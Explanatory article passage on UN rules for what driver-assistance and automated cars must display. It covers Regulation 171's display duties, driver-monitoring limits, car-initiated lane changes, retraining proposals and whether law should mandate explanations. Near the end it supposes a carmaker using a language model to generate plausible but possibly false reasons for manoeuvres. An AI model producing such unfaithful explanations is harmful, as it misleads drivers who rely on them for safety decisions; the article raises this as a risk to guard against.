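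Researchers could extend the Munich method to cover the reasons for a car's actions by asking "What is the car responding to?" and "What will it do next?" They would know the correct answers in a simulator, but with a real car they would first have to establish what caused the manoeuvre, as Kenny and colleagues tried to do by removing the traffic cone.

### What a Level 2 car must show

The main international rule for these displays is *UN Regulation No 171*, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It took effect in September 2024 and covers Level 2 cars, which it calls vehicles with "driver control assistance systems". Sixty-one parties to the underlying treaty were applying it when a later supplement went to a vote, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The United States is not a party to that treaty.

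The original text lists what the car must tell its driver. Compared with what a supervising driver might want to know, it looks like this:

| What the driver might want to know | What the car must show |
|---|---|
| Is the system on? | Whether it is active or on standby, in a way that can't be confused with any higher level of automation in the same car |
| What is it doing? | Any manoeuvre in progress |
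| What will it do next? | Any manoeuvre it proposes or is about to start |
| What has it detected? | The speed limit it has determined; other road users are not on the list |
| Why is it doing this? | Not on the list |
| How sure is it? | Any limit of the system that it detects it has reached or is approaching; confidence is not on the list |

A "manoeuvre" here is a change of path that takes the car at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel. The duty to announce manoeuvres therefore doesn't cover braking within a lane, including phantom braking. A more general clause requires the car's messages to "encourage driver understanding of system's intended control outputs". Those outputs could include braking, but the clause doesn't require a particular signal.

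In the country road example, the required information lets the driver find out why the car braked only in the least urgent case, when the car has the wrong speed limit. The car must display the limit continuously and give a sound or vibration when the limit changes, although drivers can turn that signal off permanently. If the car brakes for a shadow or for a cyclist behind a hedge, the list doesn't require it to show what it has detected.

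Under the regulation, the car may propose a lane change or other manoeuvre that the driver has to confirm only if there is "a justifiable reason" for it, and may not begin the manoeuvre unless that reason still exists. The software must therefore keep checking the reason, but the car only has to show the driver the proposed manoeuvre, not the reason for it.

The regulation deals better with a car that stops steering. Carsten and Martens described cars in which the only sign was a symbol turning from green to grey. The regulation now requires a visual warning and a sound or vibration if the system reaches a limit and the car starts to drift over a lane marking. If the system fails, the regulation still requires only a visual signal.

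Silent failures remain possible because a car can only report limits that it detects. Manufacturers must document any limits the car can't detect, and convince the approval authority that being unable to detect them doesn't make the system unsafe. They must also explain the system's limits to customers in plain language and free of charge, but UNECE acknowledges that vehicle rules can't guarantee that drivers read or understand the explanation.

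### Reading the dashboard counts as looking away

Regulation 171 requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. Above 10 km/h, it must tell the driver to look at the road after at most 5 seconds of looking elsewhere. If the driver doesn't, the car must strengthen the warning within another 3 seconds and eventually bring itself to a stop.

Looking at the dashboard or instrument panel counts as looking away from the road, so a driver who spends 5 seconds reading why the car is changing lanes would get a warning for inattention. The warning is justified, because at 130 km/h the car covers about 180 metres in that time. But it means that carmakers have to make dashboard explanations short enough to read at a glance, or use speech or a head-up display instead.

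UNECE also concedes that the monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement", so it would not have detected the problem on the Swedish test track.

### The driver's veto becomes a notice

The original regulation distinguishes manoeuvres that the driver commands, those that the car proposes and the driver confirms, and those that the car starts itself. Manoeuvres of the last kind could not yet be approved in 2024. According to a United Nations notice (2025), amendments allowing them became binding on 26 September 2025. The amendments also let some systems omit the request to put hands on the wheel, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2024).

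This changes how much the driver needs to know. A driver who doesn't understand why the car is suggesting a lane change can decline to confirm it, and the car stays in its lane. When the car starts the manoeuvre itself, it goes ahead unless the driver intervenes. Under the original text, the car was supposed to announce such a manoeuvre at least 3 seconds in advance where possible. In those 3 seconds, the driver would have to notice the message, check the mirrors, work out the reason and decide whether to intervene.

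The driver also remains responsible, and Mütze points out in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* that this includes collisions caused by a manoeuvre the driver didn't make. Writing for the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, Mütze wants to prohibit both features at Level 2 until scientists agree that they are safe.

The rules have moved the other way. In June 2026, the treaty's administrative committee adopted another series of amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. The 2025 amendments became binding after a six-month period for objections. On the same timetable, the new ones would become binding around the end of 2026 or later.

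In meeting reports excerpted in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), Norway's representative welcomed the better driver monitoring but said that more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres started by the car might bring these systems too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each new series added uses for the systems and was not meant to correct safety problems, which did not address whether such evidence existed. If nobody has measured how well drivers supervise under the existing rules, there is little basis for giving them harder manoeuvres to supervise.

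### Rules for cars that need no supervisor

At Level 3 and above, the driver doesn't have to judge each manoeuvre, so the rules can deal mainly with who is driving and when that changes. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, an early Level 3 function. A draft standard from the Automotive Research Association of India (ARAI) describes this kind of system as performing the driving task instead of the driver. It would allow the system only on roads that have no pedestrians or cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic.

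In June 2026, a UN forum approved broader rules for automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous systems. The rules take two forms under two treaties, one of which is a draft UN Regulation provisionally numbered 185. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft on 30 July, and it will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

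The other is a global technical regulation. The draft, quoted in the law firm Sidley's summary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), requires the system to give "immediate feedback to indicate success or failure" when someone tries to switch it on. That would help prevent mistakes like Shanahan's. A proposal to clarify the draft UN Regulation, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), suggested that ambient lighting or a change in the dashboard's colour could continuously inform the person who may have to take over. Both provisions concern the car's state rather than the reasons for its actions.

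The global regulation also includes a data recorder, which serves investigators rather than drivers.

The United States takes part in the treaty behind the global technical regulation. According to a Federal Register notice, each country is expected to start a process to adopt all or part of such a regulation into its own rules, but can give notice that it is unable to. The June vote therefore didn't by itself create any requirement for cars sold in the United States, and it concerns automated driving rather than Level 2. China was still writing its own counterpart to Regulation 171 in January 2026, according to its representative.

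Consumer ratings can go further than the law because carmakers compete for them. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, has an *AD Test and Assessment Protocol* for assisted driving. The protocol defines a cruise control that takes its speed from the detected limit "with or without driver confirmation". With confirmation, the driver can reject a wrong limit before the car brakes for it.

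### Retraining the driver

Better displays are only one way to help drivers do what automated systems require of them. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (Calvert and Zgonnikov, 2025) reports on a workshop at Delft University of Technology with 11 invited experts from universities, applied research institutes, industry and government. The participants thought drivers' control at Levels 2 and 3 is often not meaningful, because the task demands more than drivers can do and because drivers misunderstand the system. They also said that manufacturers often overstate what their cars can do, and that driving tests still examine how people handle a conventional car.

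One proposal is to assess drivers repeatedly instead of once. Regular check-ins or performance tests could change with new software, and training could come in modules, like the continuing education that some professions require. Drivers could also practise in immersive simulators, as pilots do.

Classroom training was not enough on the Swedish test track. A simulator has the advantage that drivers could experience the car failing to react and learn by what point they must intervene. But the workshop tested none of its proposals, and nobody knows how long such a lesson would last after months of smooth driving.

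The cars would also need repeated assessment. Participants wanted a certification system that checks software updates as well as hardware, so that an update can't make the car unsafe or harder to control without anyone noticing. The system would also help drivers correct outdated mental models if the certifier had to publish what had changed in terms drivers understand.

Calvert and Zgonnikov report general agreement on these points, but the group did not rank them, and its 11 invited members are a small sample. The paper also says Level 3 drivers must stay vigilant at all times, which is stricter than SAE's definition. It recommends that interfaces help drivers understand the car's capabilities and current mode, but doesn't ask for interfaces to give reasons.

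### Should the law require an explanation?

One argument for requiring cars to display the reason for a manoeuvre is that Regulation 171 keeps the driver responsible for manoeuvres that the car chooses, and drivers can't judge some of those choices without knowing the reason. When drivers have to confirm a manoeuvre, the software must already keep track of its reason, so displaying "slow lorry ahead" next to the proposed lane change seems a modest addition. A common rule could also give every make of car the same symbols, so that drivers don't have to learn new ones when they rent an unfamiliar car. UNECE calls for a uniform standard for these interfaces.

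Carmakers may not give specific reasons voluntarily, since vague ones reassured the passengers in Omeiza and colleagues' experiment about as well.

The most obvious objection to requiring a message for every action is that it would distract drivers. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international federation of motoring organisations, warns against underestimating the demands of supervising these systems. A message for every action would add to those demands, and in town there would probably be so many messages that drivers would ignore important ones.

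A more serious objection is that the messages could falsely reassure drivers. An inspector can easily check that a message appears, but not that it gives the real cause. A carmaker could comply by having a language model write a plausible sentence for each manoeuvre. Drivers might trust these sentences more because the law requires them, so a false one could be worse than none.

The cost of a duty to explain would depend mostly on checking that the explanations are faithful. Displaying text on a screen is cheap, but the checks would require tests in many situations, and an update to the driving model could mean repeating them. This burden would be lightest for cars with readable modules and heaviest for end-to-end networks, so a strict duty to explain would conflict with Regulation 171's aim of being neutral between technologies.

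A narrower rule could avoid much of this. It could require a car that brakes hard or proposes to leave its lane to mark the object or speed limit it is responding to, without explaining it in a sentence. An inspector could test this on a track by putting an obstacle in front of the car and then taking it away. If the car still brakes and marks something else, the first mark was wrong. The test would work for any kind of software because it needs no access to the code. The rule would not help when the car fails to detect someone, and regulators would still need evidence that drivers who see the mark make better decisions.
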